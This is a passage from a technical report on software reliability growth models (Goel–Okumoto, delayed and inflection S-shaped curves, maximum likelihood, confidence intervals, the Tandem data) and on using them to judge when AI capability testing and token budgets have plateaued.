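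This is perhaps the nearest equivalent to a software fault, but *a* now means the number of categories in the testers' classification that the model can display. Testers could treat "deceives a third party" as one category or split it into invented phone numbers, invented addresses and forged documents. Each of these three is rarer than the broad category, so the finer classification gives a larger total and a curve that takes longer to flatten. Methods for counting unseen species can be applied here, but they also need fixed categories.

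Testers must also notice the behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and that no analysis is guaranteed to find everything of interest in them. The curve may therefore partly reflect how fast the testers read the logs.

### Luck, duplicates and shared causes

Repeated attempts make lucky successes a serious problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94 per cent chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts. If a guess works once in a thousand times, 1,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks would produce about 63 false discoveries. Under elicitation guidelines from ARC Evals, now called METR, any success on very hard tasks is a warning that a lucky guess may be enough. Testers can require a second success before they count a task, but this also delays or prevents the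 discovery of real abilities that rarely produce a success. For some risks a rare success matters, for instance if an attacker can try a thousand times and check which attempt worked.

Duplicates also inflate the total. If ten tasks in a suite need the same trick, the count rises by ten when the model learns it. Staff at Tandem could trace a repeated report to a fault they already knew about, but evaluators would have to judge whether two solutions draw on the same ability, and nobody has a standard test for that.

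Shared causes probably damage the statistics most. ARC Evals distinguishes "spurious" failures, which have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. Spurious failures include a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions and a refusal that a little training would remove. Fixing the bug may unlock dozens of tasks in an afternoon. The Poisson models assume that discoveries arrive independently, so an expected count of 40 has a standard deviation of about 6. If the tasks are unlocked in independent groups of eight, the standard deviation is about 18. The fitted curve might still be right on average, but the usual margin of error would be about a third of the correct width.

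One response is to count the causes of failure. ARC Evals advises testers to continue until they have fixed every spurious failure and either dealt with all the major types of failure or fixed the top five and found new types emerging. A fixable cause is much like a software fault, since testers find it, repair it and do not meet it again. However, a curve fitted to counts of these causes would estimate how many defects remain in the test set-up, not how many tasks they affect, and one defect could hide ability on a single task or on fifty. ARC Evals describes its categories as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

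### Working with the score directly

Evaluators do not have to turn scores into events. They can fit a curve with a ceiling to the score itself, for instance

S(t) = c − d · e^(−kt)

where c is the score that the model approaches as effort grows, d is the gap at the start and k sets how fast the gap closes. This *saturating regression* has the same shape as the Goel–Okumoto curve, but c is a level of performance, so nobody has to decide what counts as one ability.

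It assumes, however, that a ceiling exists and that the chosen formula describes the approach to it. The estimate sometimes rests on very little data. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark built from real jobs, estimated a ceiling of 57 per cent from three data points and applied it to two other agents. The paper called the numbers rough and listed the problems, including that the later attempts used feedback on the earlier ones. Fowler and colleagues fitted curves with an asymptote to correct their estimates for luck, and warned that extrapolating from fewer than ten runs is risky.

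Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify statistical faults in regressions on coverage. The points on the curve are not independent, because they come from the same runs, and some are much noisier than others. A term that dominates at small numbers of attempts can also hide the slower term that determines long-run coverage. The researchers obtained better forecasts by estimating the distribution of success rates from the number of successes on each task. Their method still needs fresh, independent attempts, so it does not apply to a model that learns from its earlier errors.

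*Extreme value theory* tries to estimate the limit from the highest scores alone. For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold u follow approximately the same formula. Among scores above u, the share that exceed it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape, determines whether there is a ceiling. If ξ is negative, the scores cannot go beyond u − σ/ξ. If it is zero or positive, they have no limit. With u = 60 and σ = 5, a shape of −0.25 gives a ceiling of 80, a shape of −0.10 gives 110, and a shape of −0.05 gives 160. A small error in ξ can therefore move the answer a long way. If the score cannot exceed 100, the fit can exclude impossible values, as *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) suggests, but then the ceiling may partly reflect the marking scheme.

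The best-known trials of extreme-value theory are in sport. According to Tilburg University, an early analysis by two of its econometricians put the limit for the men's 100 metres at 9.29 seconds. *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* (2011) gave 9.51. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) used 25,244 times from 5,618 men and estimated 9.56, just under Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, with a 95 per cent lower bound of 9.49. Their estimate is based on roughly the fastest 5 per cent of the times, which is more than 1,200. For an AI evaluator with 200 runs, the top 5 per cent would be only ten. They also restrict the result to current conditions, so it does not allow for a new kind of shoe or training. Similarly, a ceiling estimated for a language model would apply only to one prompt and scaffold.

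The theory also assumes that the recorded scores measure performance, which may be false if somebody chose the tests based on earlier results. Leonelli (2026), in *How much can a human being lift?*, studied 117,892 attempts in Olympic weightlifting, where competitors choose each weight themselves and only the heaviest success counts. A result of 185 kilograms shows that the lifter could lift at least 185 that day. Leonelli modelled the attempts and the choice of weights together, and found that analysing best lifts alone would put the men's ceilings 6 and 12 kilograms higher in the two lifts. But he could not tell from competition results how far below their limits lifters set their weights, and had to use outside evidence. Evaluators who choose the next task based on what the model has just done would face a similar difficulty.

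Some evidence suggests that extreme value methods work on language models within a fixed setting. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast how often later queries would bring out a behaviour with high probability, even when none of the test queries had done so. The forecasts were good, but an alternative that assumed a log-normal distribution produced extreme underestimates. The results therefore depended heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, where the testers had no observations.

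### Units of effort

A discovery curve can change shape when the unit of effort changes. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) distinguishes attempts per task from the total cost of all attempts. Suppose testers go repeatedly through the earlier suite of 100 tasks with evenly spread success rates, dropping each task once the model has solved it. Each halving of the number of unsolved tasks requires roughly doubling the attempts per task, but adds only about 70 attempts to the total, because fewer tasks remain in each round. Plotted against total attempts, the results follow the Goel–Okumoto pattern almost exactly. Two teams that measure effort differently could therefore fit different models to the same results and both get a good fit.

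Calendar time can mislead in the opposite direction. If a team doubles its attempts every week, the chance of a new best score stays at about one half each week, even though neither the model nor the prompt is improving. The total number of record scores then rises in a straight line when plotted by week.

Money and tokens are easy to add up, but the totals include whatever the agent happened to spend them on. The App Store test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. A curve plotted against total cost would have shown the waiting as a long period of testing without discoveries.

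Expert hours are a more serious problem because they can't be converted into attempts at a fixed rate. A better prompt or tool changes the distribution that the attempts sample from, so a task that would have needed 10,000 attempts may then need three. Combining both kinds of effort into a single t hides whether the model or the method is near its limit. It would be safer to record attempts, tokens and staff hours separately for each discovery, and to start a new curve whenever the set-up changes.

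## Choosing between concave and S-shaped curves

On a concave discovery curve, each hour of testing reveals fewer new faults on average than the hour before. The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto curves both have this shape. An S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, then steepens, then flattens. A team partway through a test needs to know which curve it is on, because a week with few new faults could mean that few faults are left or that testing is still in the slow start of an S-shaped curve.

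The choice depends on whether the remaining faults become easier or harder to find as testing continues. Dividing the failure intensity by the number of undiscovered faults gives the average rate at which testers find each one. In the Goel–Okumoto model, this rate is a constant b, so the curve flattens only because fewer faults remain. If some faults are easier to find than others, the rate falls as testers find the easy ones, and the curve bends early and then levels off very slowly. The curve is S-shaped only if the rate at first rises fast enough to outweigh the shrinking number of faults.

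Wood describes two ways this can happen. The first tests may repeat what the developers have already run, so the rate of fault discovery rises only when the testers try something new. Or faults in one product may block the testing of another. If an operating system keeps crashing, the hours spent testing an application on it still count as testing time, but testers find few of the application's faults. Once programmers have repaired the operating system, the rest of the curve looks concave.

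### Two S-shaped models

Yamada, Ohba and Osaki (1983), in *S-Shaped Reliability Growth Modeling for Software Error Detection*, proposed what is now called the delayed S-shaped model:

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

λ(t) = ab²t · e^(−bt)

The formula follows if each fault goes through two stages before it is recorded, such as a first failure and then a diagnosis, and the time each stage takes has the same exponential distribution as in the Goel–Okumoto model, with mean 1/b. The intensity starts at zero and peaks at t = 1/b, the curve's inflection point. By then the testers should have found 1 − 2/e of the faults, or about 26 per cent. With a = 102 and b = 0.0005 per hour, they would find about 9 faults in the first 1,000 hours, 18 in the second and 2 in the tenth.

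Ohba (1984), in *Inflection S-Shaped Software Reliability Growth Model*, dealt with faults that hide other faults:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + c · e^(−bt))

In this model, the rate at which testers find each remaining fault rises from b/(1 + c) to b. If a share r of the faults is detectable at the start, then c = (1 − r)/r. The curve has an inflection only if c is greater than 1, meaning fewer than half of the faults are detectable at the start. If one fifth are detectable, c is 4 and the inflection comes at about 1.39/b, when testers have found 37.5 per cent of the faults. If all are detectable, c is zero and the formula reduces to Goel–Okumoto. A team can therefore fit this model without choosing a shape in advance.

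### The models compared at Tandem

Wood fitted nine models to Tandem's first release as the weekly data came in. The last row of the table gives the actual counts, including the 34 faults found in the year after testing.

| Model | Shape | Estimated total, week 10 | Week 14 | Week 20 | Remaining faults implied at week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | S | 71 | 91 | 102 | 2 |
| Yamada Rayleigh | S | 77 | 98 | 111 | 11 |
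| Gompertz | S | 96 | 107 | 112 | 12 |
| Goel–Okumoto | Concave | 98 | 129 | 133 | 33 |
| Musa–Okumoto | Concave, no limit | 140 | 161 | 160 | 60 |
| Yamada exponential | Concave | 152 | 204 | 213 | 113 |
| Pareto | Concave, long tail | 757 | 735 | 462 | 362 |
| *Actual count* | | *75* | *93* | *100* | *34* |

The other two models, the Weibull and the Hossain–Dahiya, gave exactly the same results as Goel–Okumoto. Although both can produce an S shape with the right parameters, their best-fitting curves did not start slowly. The Hossain–Dahiya formula is the same as Ohba's.

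The delayed S-shaped model did badly because Tandem's testers found faults quickly at the start. They found 16 in the first 519 hours, whereas the example curve above, with a total of 102, would give about 3. To make up for a slow start, an S-shaped curve must climb steeply in the middle and then flatten sharply, so it predicts few further discoveries. At week 10 the estimated total was 71, although the testers had already found 75. Wood fitted the model by least squares, which minimises the curve's distance from the data as a whole but doesn't require the estimated total to be at least the number of faults already found.

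Knowing that the curve was concave still left the total uncertain, because the Pareto estimate was three and a half times the Goel–Okumoto estimate and both curves are concave. Preferring steady estimates would not have picked the best model either. From week 12 onwards, the Gompertz estimates stayed between 107 and 114, a narrower range than the Goel–Okumoto estimates, but they missed about two-thirds of the faults still to come. Wood printed the full comparison only for this release. On the next release, Goel–Okumoto predicted 64 remaining faults and 8 appeared, so a model that tends to estimate low might well have done better.

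### Eighty-eight open source projects

Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) made a much larger comparison in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*. They collected about 384,000 fault reports from 88 GitHub projects and fitted nine models to each project and to each of 29 individual releases, for a total of 1,053 fits.

Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. Eight of the nine models averaged above 0.93. The log-logistic, a flexible curve that can be S-shaped, came first with 0.979, and the delayed S-shaped model came last with 0.896. Goel–Okumoto averaged 0.935 and Musa–Okumoto 0.931. The four best models all have at least three parameters, and R² does not penalise extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion does, and when the researchers used it they found no significant difference among the nine.

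The ranking also varied with the kind of project. The delayed S-shaped model averaged 0.987 on system tools and 0.842 on administration and monitoring software. On databases, the Hossain–Dahiya model reached 0.988 while most of the others were below 0.88. The researchers left out releases with fewer than 20 faults because the models fit them so poorly.

These scores are high, but a high R² is easy to get from a cumulative count, because the count can only go up. A straight line through Tandem's twenty weekly totals has an R² of 0.98, even though it implies that testing will keep revealing faults at the same rate for ever. Mičko and colleagues point out that they tested only how well the models fitted, and that a model can fit well and predict badly. They mention an earlier study of five open source projects in which the Weibull model had the best fit and the worst predictions of the three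 models tried.

### Scoring the candidates

Before comparing models, a team can check whether discoveries are slowing. Laplace's trend test compares the average discovery time with the midpoint of the testing period. In Tandem's first release, the average discovery time was about 3,600 hours, well before the midpoint of 5,000, which suggests that discoveries were slowing. If the average is close to the midpoint, a growth model is unlikely to give a sensible estimate of total faults, although a discovery rate that rises and then falls can also put the average there.

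*Information criteria* weigh fit against complexity. If L is the likelihood, meaning the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data, k the number of parameters and n the number of observations, then the Akaike and Bayesian criteria are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. An extra parameter improves the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. With 20 weekly observations, it must raise ln L by more than about 1.5 to improve the BIC. The comparison is valid only if every model is fitted to the same data, and even then each model is scored on the data used to fit it.

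*One-step-ahead predictive likelihood* avoids this. The team fits each model to the record up to one week, notes the probability the model gives to the next week's actual count, and repeats this through the whole test. The model's score is the product of these probabilities. Suppose the expected count for next week is 5 under one model and 8 under another, and the testers find 5. The Poisson probability of this result is 0.18 under the first model and 0.09 under the second, which favours the first by about 1.9 to 1. Ten such weeks would favour it by more than 600 to 1.

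In *Evaluation of Competing Software Reliability Predictions* (1986), Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood added a graph that shows the direction of the error. For each failure, the team works out u, the probability the model had given to a wait no longer than the one that occurred. If a model gave a 30 per cent chance of a failure within 10 hours, and the failure came at exactly 10 hours, u is 0.3. Good forecasts produce values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The *u-plot* shows the share of values at or below each level, which should follow the diagonal. A plot above the diagonal has too many small values, which means that failures tended to come sooner than forecast and the model was too optimistic. But optimism early in a test can cancel out pessimism later, so a good u-plot is not enough by itself.

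The simplest check is to fit the models to the first part of the record and compare their predictions with the rest. At Tandem, doing this in week 10 would have ruled out the delayed S-shaped model immediately and the Yamada Rayleigh model a week later, when the fault count reached 81. It would also have counted against Goel–Okumoto, whose final estimate was the best of all, because the count passed its earlier estimate of 98 in week 17. No count could have passed the Pareto model's estimate of 757. To detect an estimate that is too high, the team should compare the number of new faults the model predicts for the next few weeks with the number they find.

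None of these methods can determine where the curve levels off. The Goel–Okumoto estimate for Tandem's first release is 133 faults. If the release contained 100 more, each of which testing exposes at a rate of one in a million per hour, 10,000 hours of testing would be expected to find about one of them. The true total would be 233, but the test record and every score computed from it would be almost the same. If 5,000 customer machines ran continuously and triggered the faults at the same rate, each of the 100 extra faults would cause about 44 failures a year.

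A good score is therefore a reason to trust a model's predictions for the next few weeks of testing. For the total number of faults, it is safer to report the range given by all the models that score about equally well, even if that range is very wide.

### Success against token budget

If evaluators elicit a model by repeating the same prompt and the attempts are independent, the expected number of tasks solved at least once is always concave in the number of attempts. A task with chance p of being solved on each attempt has chance 1 − (1 − p)^n of having been solved after n attempts. This rises by less with every attempt, and a sum of such curves cannot be S-shaped. A clear S-shape therefore suggests that something is changing or blocking progress. The staff may be learning how to prompt the model, a broken tool may be blocking many tasks at once, or the model may be learning from feedback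 during a long run. Tasks that need many steps also produce a slow start, since no run can succeed until it has completed every step.

Published curves can be deceptive because they usually have a logarithmic budget axis. A Goel–Okumoto curve looks S-shaped on such an axis. A rising straight line on it represents sharply slowing growth, since each equal gain requires multiplying the budget by the same factor.

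The AI Security Institute's warning about fixed budgets is based on *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and plotted the average score against the number of tokens used. On five of the benchmarks, they compared the usual published budget with a larger one. The last column below divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget to make the rows easier to compare.

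| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
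| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the room for improvement on TerminalBench as small, but they raised the token budget by only about a third. All six models were still improving when the tokens ran out, as were all ten models on a set of hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

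Newer models gained more from large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first. On the hacking tasks, newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets and then gained more from each tenfold increase. AISI measures this by the length of hacking task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best recent models, the estimated length was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The estimated trend among leading models over the past year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, so a fixed limit understated both the level and the pace of progress.

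Some of the curves may be flat more because of how the test was run than because of the models' limits. The researchers ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than nine in ten of the unsolved runs ended this way, with tokens left. On HealthBench, where the table suggests no further gains were available, splitting the same budget among ten shorter runs raised the share of questions with an above-median score from 50 to 78 per cent.

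In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a group of government institutes (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a different kind of plateau when they tested two unnamed models on two sets of hacking tasks. On the harder set, Cybench, doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped Model E, even though it ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts. How often a model hits the limit is therefore a poor guide to whether raising it would help. The extra tokens may have helped so little because Model E tended to repeat itself. In 55 per cent of all its runs, the transcripts show nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next at some point. Seah and colleagues concluded that both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

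*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that other agents' success on Cybench rose with their token budget, though unevenly, so the plateau was not a property of the benchmark itself. The study found little benefit from larger budgets on a defensive benchmark, where agents often kept searching after missing the crucial evidence.

### What an early stop would miss

If the expected curve is concave, the next million tokens should bring no more new successes, on average, than the last million did, which gives some protection to a tester who stops early. The early tokens may also have produced most of the successes. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, imposed a tight token limit on a small open model that was repairing short programs. Average use fell from about 10,100 tokens per run to 630, while the success rate fell from 73.5 to 53.5 per cent. The limited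 runs therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the successes with about six per cent of the tokens. The remaining 20 points still matter if the purpose of the test is to find the most a model can do.

Different ways of using tokens can also produce curves that cross. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks. With independent attempts, it solved 80 per cent within 1,000 tokens and about the same within 5,000. With feedback on each attempt, it solved only 58 per cent within 1,000 tokens but 93 per cent within 5,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 tokens would have chosen independent attempts, the weaker method at 5,000. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on open-ended tasks, where agents working continuously gained quickly at first but eventually fell behind independent attempts.

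On an S-shaped curve, a tester who stops before the inflection can greatly underestimate what a longer test would show. Suppose a model must complete the 32 steps of a network attack in order, and the number of tokens each step takes is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 million. The chance of finishing the attack is about 3 in 10,000 within 16 million tokens and about one half within 32 million. A tester who stopped at 16 million and counted only completed attacks would almost certainly report a score of zero. But the average run would have completed about 16 steps by then, so a tester who also counted steps would see that the model was halfway through.

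## Why early estimates of the total are unstable

Even a suitable curve can give a useless estimate of the total, *a*. Early in a test, the Goel–Okumoto estimate can halve or double within a few weeks, and sometimes the best-fitting value is infinite. A short test record contains very little information about *a*, so better software for fitting the curve would not help much.

### The likelihood equations

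The usual way to fit the model is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the a and b that make the observed record most probable. Suppose testers found n faults at efforts t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and stopped at T. For a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, the likelihood of this record is the product of the failure intensities at the n discoveries, times a factor for finding nothing in between:

L = λ(t₁) · λ(t₂) · … · λ(tₙ) · e^(−m(T))

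The Goel–Okumoto intensity is ab · e^(−bt), so the logarithm of L is

ln L = n ln a + n ln b − b(t₁ + … + tₙ) − a(1 − e^(−bT))

At the maximum, ln L has zero slope in both a and b. Zero slope in a gives

a = n / (1 − e^(−bT))

which means that the fitted curve passes exactly through the final count. Zero slope in b gives

n/b − (t₁ + … + tₙ) − aT · e^(−bT) = 0

Substituting the first result into the second, dividing by n and writing t̄ for the average discovery time leaves one equation for b:

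t̄ = 1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1)

A computer has to solve this numerically. The right-hand side is the average discovery time that the model expects. It is close to T/2 when b is tiny, because discoveries then arrive at an almost constant rate, and it falls steadily towards zero as b grows. A positive b therefore exists only if

t̄ < T/2

If the average failure time is at or after T/2, the midpoint of testing, the likelihood keeps rising as a grows and b shrinks, so the estimated total is infinite. Laplace's trend test also compares the average failure time with this midpoint.

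*Large sample theory for statistical inference in several software reliability models* (Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen) credits this condition to Moek in 1984. *Estimating the parameters of a non-homogeneous Poisson-process model for software reliability* (Hossain and Dahiya, 1993) also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for finite, positive and unique estimates. Many teams have only weekly counts. For them, *Inference in nonhomogeneous Poisson process models, with applications to software reliability* (Jean, 1998) derives a version of the same rule that treats every fault as if it occurred at the midpoint of its week.

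Jelinski and Moranda's model has a matching condition. *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* (1981) gave one form of it and traced many of the model's nonsensical results to records in which reliability was getting worse. For a test that ends at T, the condition works out as

t̄ < (T/2)(1 + 1/n)

The Jelinski–Moranda condition for a finite estimate is slightly easier to meet. With ten faults in 100 hours, the average detection time must be below 55 hours, compared with 50 for Goel–Okumoto. If the average is exactly 50, the Goel–Okumoto total is infinite and the Jelinski–Moranda total is about 21, even though the two models cannot be distinguished from a single record.

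### Ten discoveries in 100 hours

Take the ten faults further. With n and T settled, the Goel–Okumoto estimate depends only on the average discovery time:

| Average discovery time (hours) | Estimated total | Initial rate, ab (faults per 100 hours) | Expected faults by 50 hours | Forecast for the next 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 17.4 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 45 | 22 | 13.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 49 | 88 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
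| 50 | infinite | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

All four curves reach ten faults at 100 hours, and at 50 hours they differ by at most one and a half faults. If one of the ten faults had been found 40 hours earlier, the average detection time would have fallen from 49 hours to 45, and the estimated total would have fallen from 88 faults to 22.

The estimated total depends on the average discovery time, which varies by chance. When faults are discovered at a constant average rate over 100 hours, the standard deviation is about 29 hours for a single discovery time and about 9 hours for the average of ten. Even with an endless supply of faults, the average would therefore be 40 hours or less about one time in seven, and the team would then conclude that at most four faults remained.

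The reason is that early data fix the product ab and say hardly anything about a alone. While bt is small, the curve is approximately

m(t) ≈ abt − (ab)²t²/(2a)

The first term is a straight line with slope ab. The second term bends the curve, and only this term depends on a separately from the product ab. With an initial rate of 10 faults per 100 hours, the curve after 100 hours is about half a fault below the straight line if the total is 100, and about a twentieth of a fault below if the total is 1,000. The number of faults found in that time would vary by about three by chance, so nobody could tell the two curves apart.

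The forecast for the next 100 hours is much less sensitive. In the table, it ranges from about 3 to 10 faults, while the estimated number remaining ranges from 4 to infinity.

### How many discoveries it takes

Jean simulated 2,000 tests for each of several program sizes and counted how often the estimated total was infinite. Each test stopped when the expected share of faults found reached either 50 or 90 per cent.

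| Expected total | Goel–Okumoto, half found | Jelinski–Moranda, half found | Goel–Okumoto, 90 per cent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 29% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 26% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 17% | 10% | 0 |
| 100 | 8% | 5% | 0 |
| 200 | 2% | 2% | 0 |

These simulated programs followed the model exactly, so the infinite estimates are due to chance and not to a badly chosen curve. A finite estimate can still be far from the true total.

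The problem is worse for large programs early in testing. Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, showed that when testers have found only a small fraction of the faults, the Jelinski–Moranda estimate is infinite about half the time. Berchenko (2026), in *Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size*, found that in a program with N faults, it takes on the order of N^(2/3) discoveries before the record contains appreciable evidence that the number of faults is finite. For 1,000 faults, that is about 100 discoveries. By Berchenko's formulas, the estimate would still be infinite nearly 40% of the time at that point, and lowering the chance to 5% would take roughly 300 discoveries.

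For a word-processing system in Jean's thesis, an unrestricted fit after 22 failures gave an estimated total of −6. The equations produce a negative total when discoveries are speeding up. After 278 failures, the estimate was 402, with a 95 per cent interval of 326 to 494.

### The Tandem estimates week by week

These are Wood's weekly Goel–Okumoto estimates of the total, fitted by least squares to execution hours:

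| End of week | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | – | 163 | – |
| 9 | – | – | 107 | – |
| 10 | 98 | 203 | 93 | 84 |
| 11 | 107 | 192 | 87 | 53 |
| 12 | 116 | 179 | 84 | 44 |
| 13 | 123 | 178 | | 45 |
| 14 | 129 | 184 | | 46 |
| 15 | 129 | 184 | | 48 |
| 16 | 134 | 183 | | 48 |
| 17 | 139 | 182 | | 50 |
| 18 | 138 | 183 | | 51 |
| 19 | 135 | 184 | | 52 |
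| 20 | 133 | | | |
| *Found by the end of the first year* | *134* | *128* | *81* | *51* |

Release 3 had the least data and the least stable estimates, which fell from 163 to 84 in four weeks. One week before the table begins, the fit gave 5,000 faults when Wood entered the actual test hours and 400 when he entered percentages of the planned hours. Changing the unit of time should not change the total. The fitting program was probably searching an almost flat surface, so its result depended on its starting point. The midpoint rule supports this. By the end of week 7, the average discovery time was about 1,430 hours, slightly more than half of the 2,818 hours tested, so maximum likelihood would have given an infinite total.

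In Release 4, the estimated total number of faults dropped from 84 to 44 in two weeks, after 2,780 hours of testing revealed only three faults. It then gradually rose to 52.

Wood concluded that the estimates settle about 60 per cent of the way through testing, which agreed with earlier experience elsewhere. Measured in execution hours, the figure was nearer 70 per cent. He thought this was early enough, since managers would not watch the model closely until near the end. But his criterion for stability, a change of no more than 10 per cent from week to week, is weak. The estimate for Release 1 met it every week from week 10 to week 17 while climbing from 98 to 139.

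Nor did a settled estimate have to be right. Release 2 was the steadiest of the four from week 12 onwards and ended furthest from the field count:

| Release | Predicted residual faults, least squares | Predicted residual faults, maximum likelihood | Found in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 22 | 34 |
| 2 | 64 | 68 | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 9 |

The least-squares predictions for the other three releases are very close to the field results. However, Wood preferred least squares partly because it agreed slightly better with those results, so they are not an independent test of the method. Maximum likelihood, applied to the same final data, missed a third of the residual faults in Release 1 and predicted twice the actual number in Release 4. Wood later got a much better prediction for Release 2 by combining it with Release 3 in a two-stage model.

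### Intervals for the total

A single number doesn't show this uncertainty, so a team should ask for a confidence interval. The common shortcut, the *Wald interval*, adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which assumes that errors in the estimate follow a normal curve. That works poorly here because a large *a* with a small *b* fits nearly as well as a small *a* with a large *b*. When Jean plotted the pairs that fitted a set of 86 failures about equally well, they formed a banana shape, whereas the normal approximation assumes an ellipse. Replacing the parameter *a* with the initial slope *ab* made the shape more regular.

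*Profile likelihood* avoids the normal approximation. For each possible total, the analyst finds the b that gives the highest ln L. The 95 per cent interval contains every total whose highest ln L is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. For the ten faults with an average discovery time of 40 hours, the best estimate of the total is 14, but ln L for an infinite total is only 0.61 lower, so the interval has no upper limit. The limit would be finite only if the average were below about 32 hours, and the estimated total would then be about 11. With ten discoveries, the team can therefore rule out an infinite total only when it appears to have found nearly all the faults.

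Geurts and colleagues compared the methods on a Dutch system for registering aircraft movements, which had 43 recorded failures, counting each fault once. They fitted the Jelinski–Moranda model as if testing had stopped earlier. Their table includes limits from Spreij's method, which uses the exact distribution of the estimate. The limits below are one-sided, at the 95 per cent level.

| Failures so far | Estimated total | Upper limit, Wald | Upper limit, likelihood ratio | Upper limit, exact |
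|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 124 | 2,671 | infinite | infinite |
| 14 | 16 | 22 | 72 | 60 |
| 20 | 112 | 772 | infinite | infinite |
| 30 | 40 | 56 | 121 | 113 |
| 34 | 39 | 47 | 57 | 54 |
| 40 | 47 | 58 | 72 | 69 |

After 14 failures, the model's estimate of the total was 16 faults, with an upper Wald limit of 22, but 29 more faults then appeared. A team that trusted either figure would have stopped testing with two-thirds of the known faults still in the program. The likelihood-ratio limit, which comes from the profile likelihood, and the exact limit were both high enough to include all 43 faults. However, such limits are often infinite, which reflects the uncertainty in the data but gives a manager no figure to budget for.

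Wood found that maximum likelihood gave the most credible intervals of the methods he tried, but they were still very wide. At the end of Release 4, with 42 faults found, the 90 per cent interval for the total ran from 51 to 106. This implies 9 to 64 remaining faults, compared with an estimate of 20. In his experience, 90 per cent intervals were often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining faults. A week earlier, one version of least squares had given an interval from −3,196 to 3,846.

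All of these intervals take the Goel–Okumoto or Jelinski–Moranda curve for granted, and the disagreement between models comes on top.

### Borrowed data and longer tests

Using more of the team's own data can steady the estimate. Wood also fitted the curve to all problem reports, including duplicates and false alarms, then multiplied the predicted total by the share of reports that had proved to be new faults, usually about 60 per cent. In week 8 of Release 3, this gave an estimate of 127 faults, compared with 163 from the ordinary fit. By the end it gave 88, and the eventual count was 81. He also didn't have to wait a week or two for developers to analyse new reports. The extra reports are useful only if the share of new faults stays fairly constant.

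Another option is to take b from an earlier project. The first likelihood equation then gives the total directly, and it is always finite. If a previous release had b = 0.006 per hour, ten faults in 100 hours imply a total of about 22. If the right value for the new release is 0.003, the total is about 39. The estimate is now stable, but its accuracy depends on how similar the two projects are. Putting a prior distribution on the parameters is a more flexible way to use earlier data, but it has the same weakness.

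According to *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (Kim, Ryu and Baik, 2025), researchers first reused models and fault discovery rates from projects they judged similar, with no systematic way of choosing them. Later work selected projects by statistical similarity, but firms rarely publish their fault records, and many of the public records date from the 1980s and 1990s. Kim and colleagues therefore generated artificial records from four standard growth models, kept those that resembled the target project, and trained a neural network on them. On 60 real records, the network's forecasts were up to 23.3 per cent more accurate than the traditional models' forecasts. Adding too many artificial records made the forecasts worse.

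That result is about how a discovery curve continues, and it is weaker evidence about totals because the public records seldom include the number of faults that remained when they ended. All four generating models also have a finite total, so the network learned only from curves that level off, and its output would be a poor guide to whether a new curve levels off at all.

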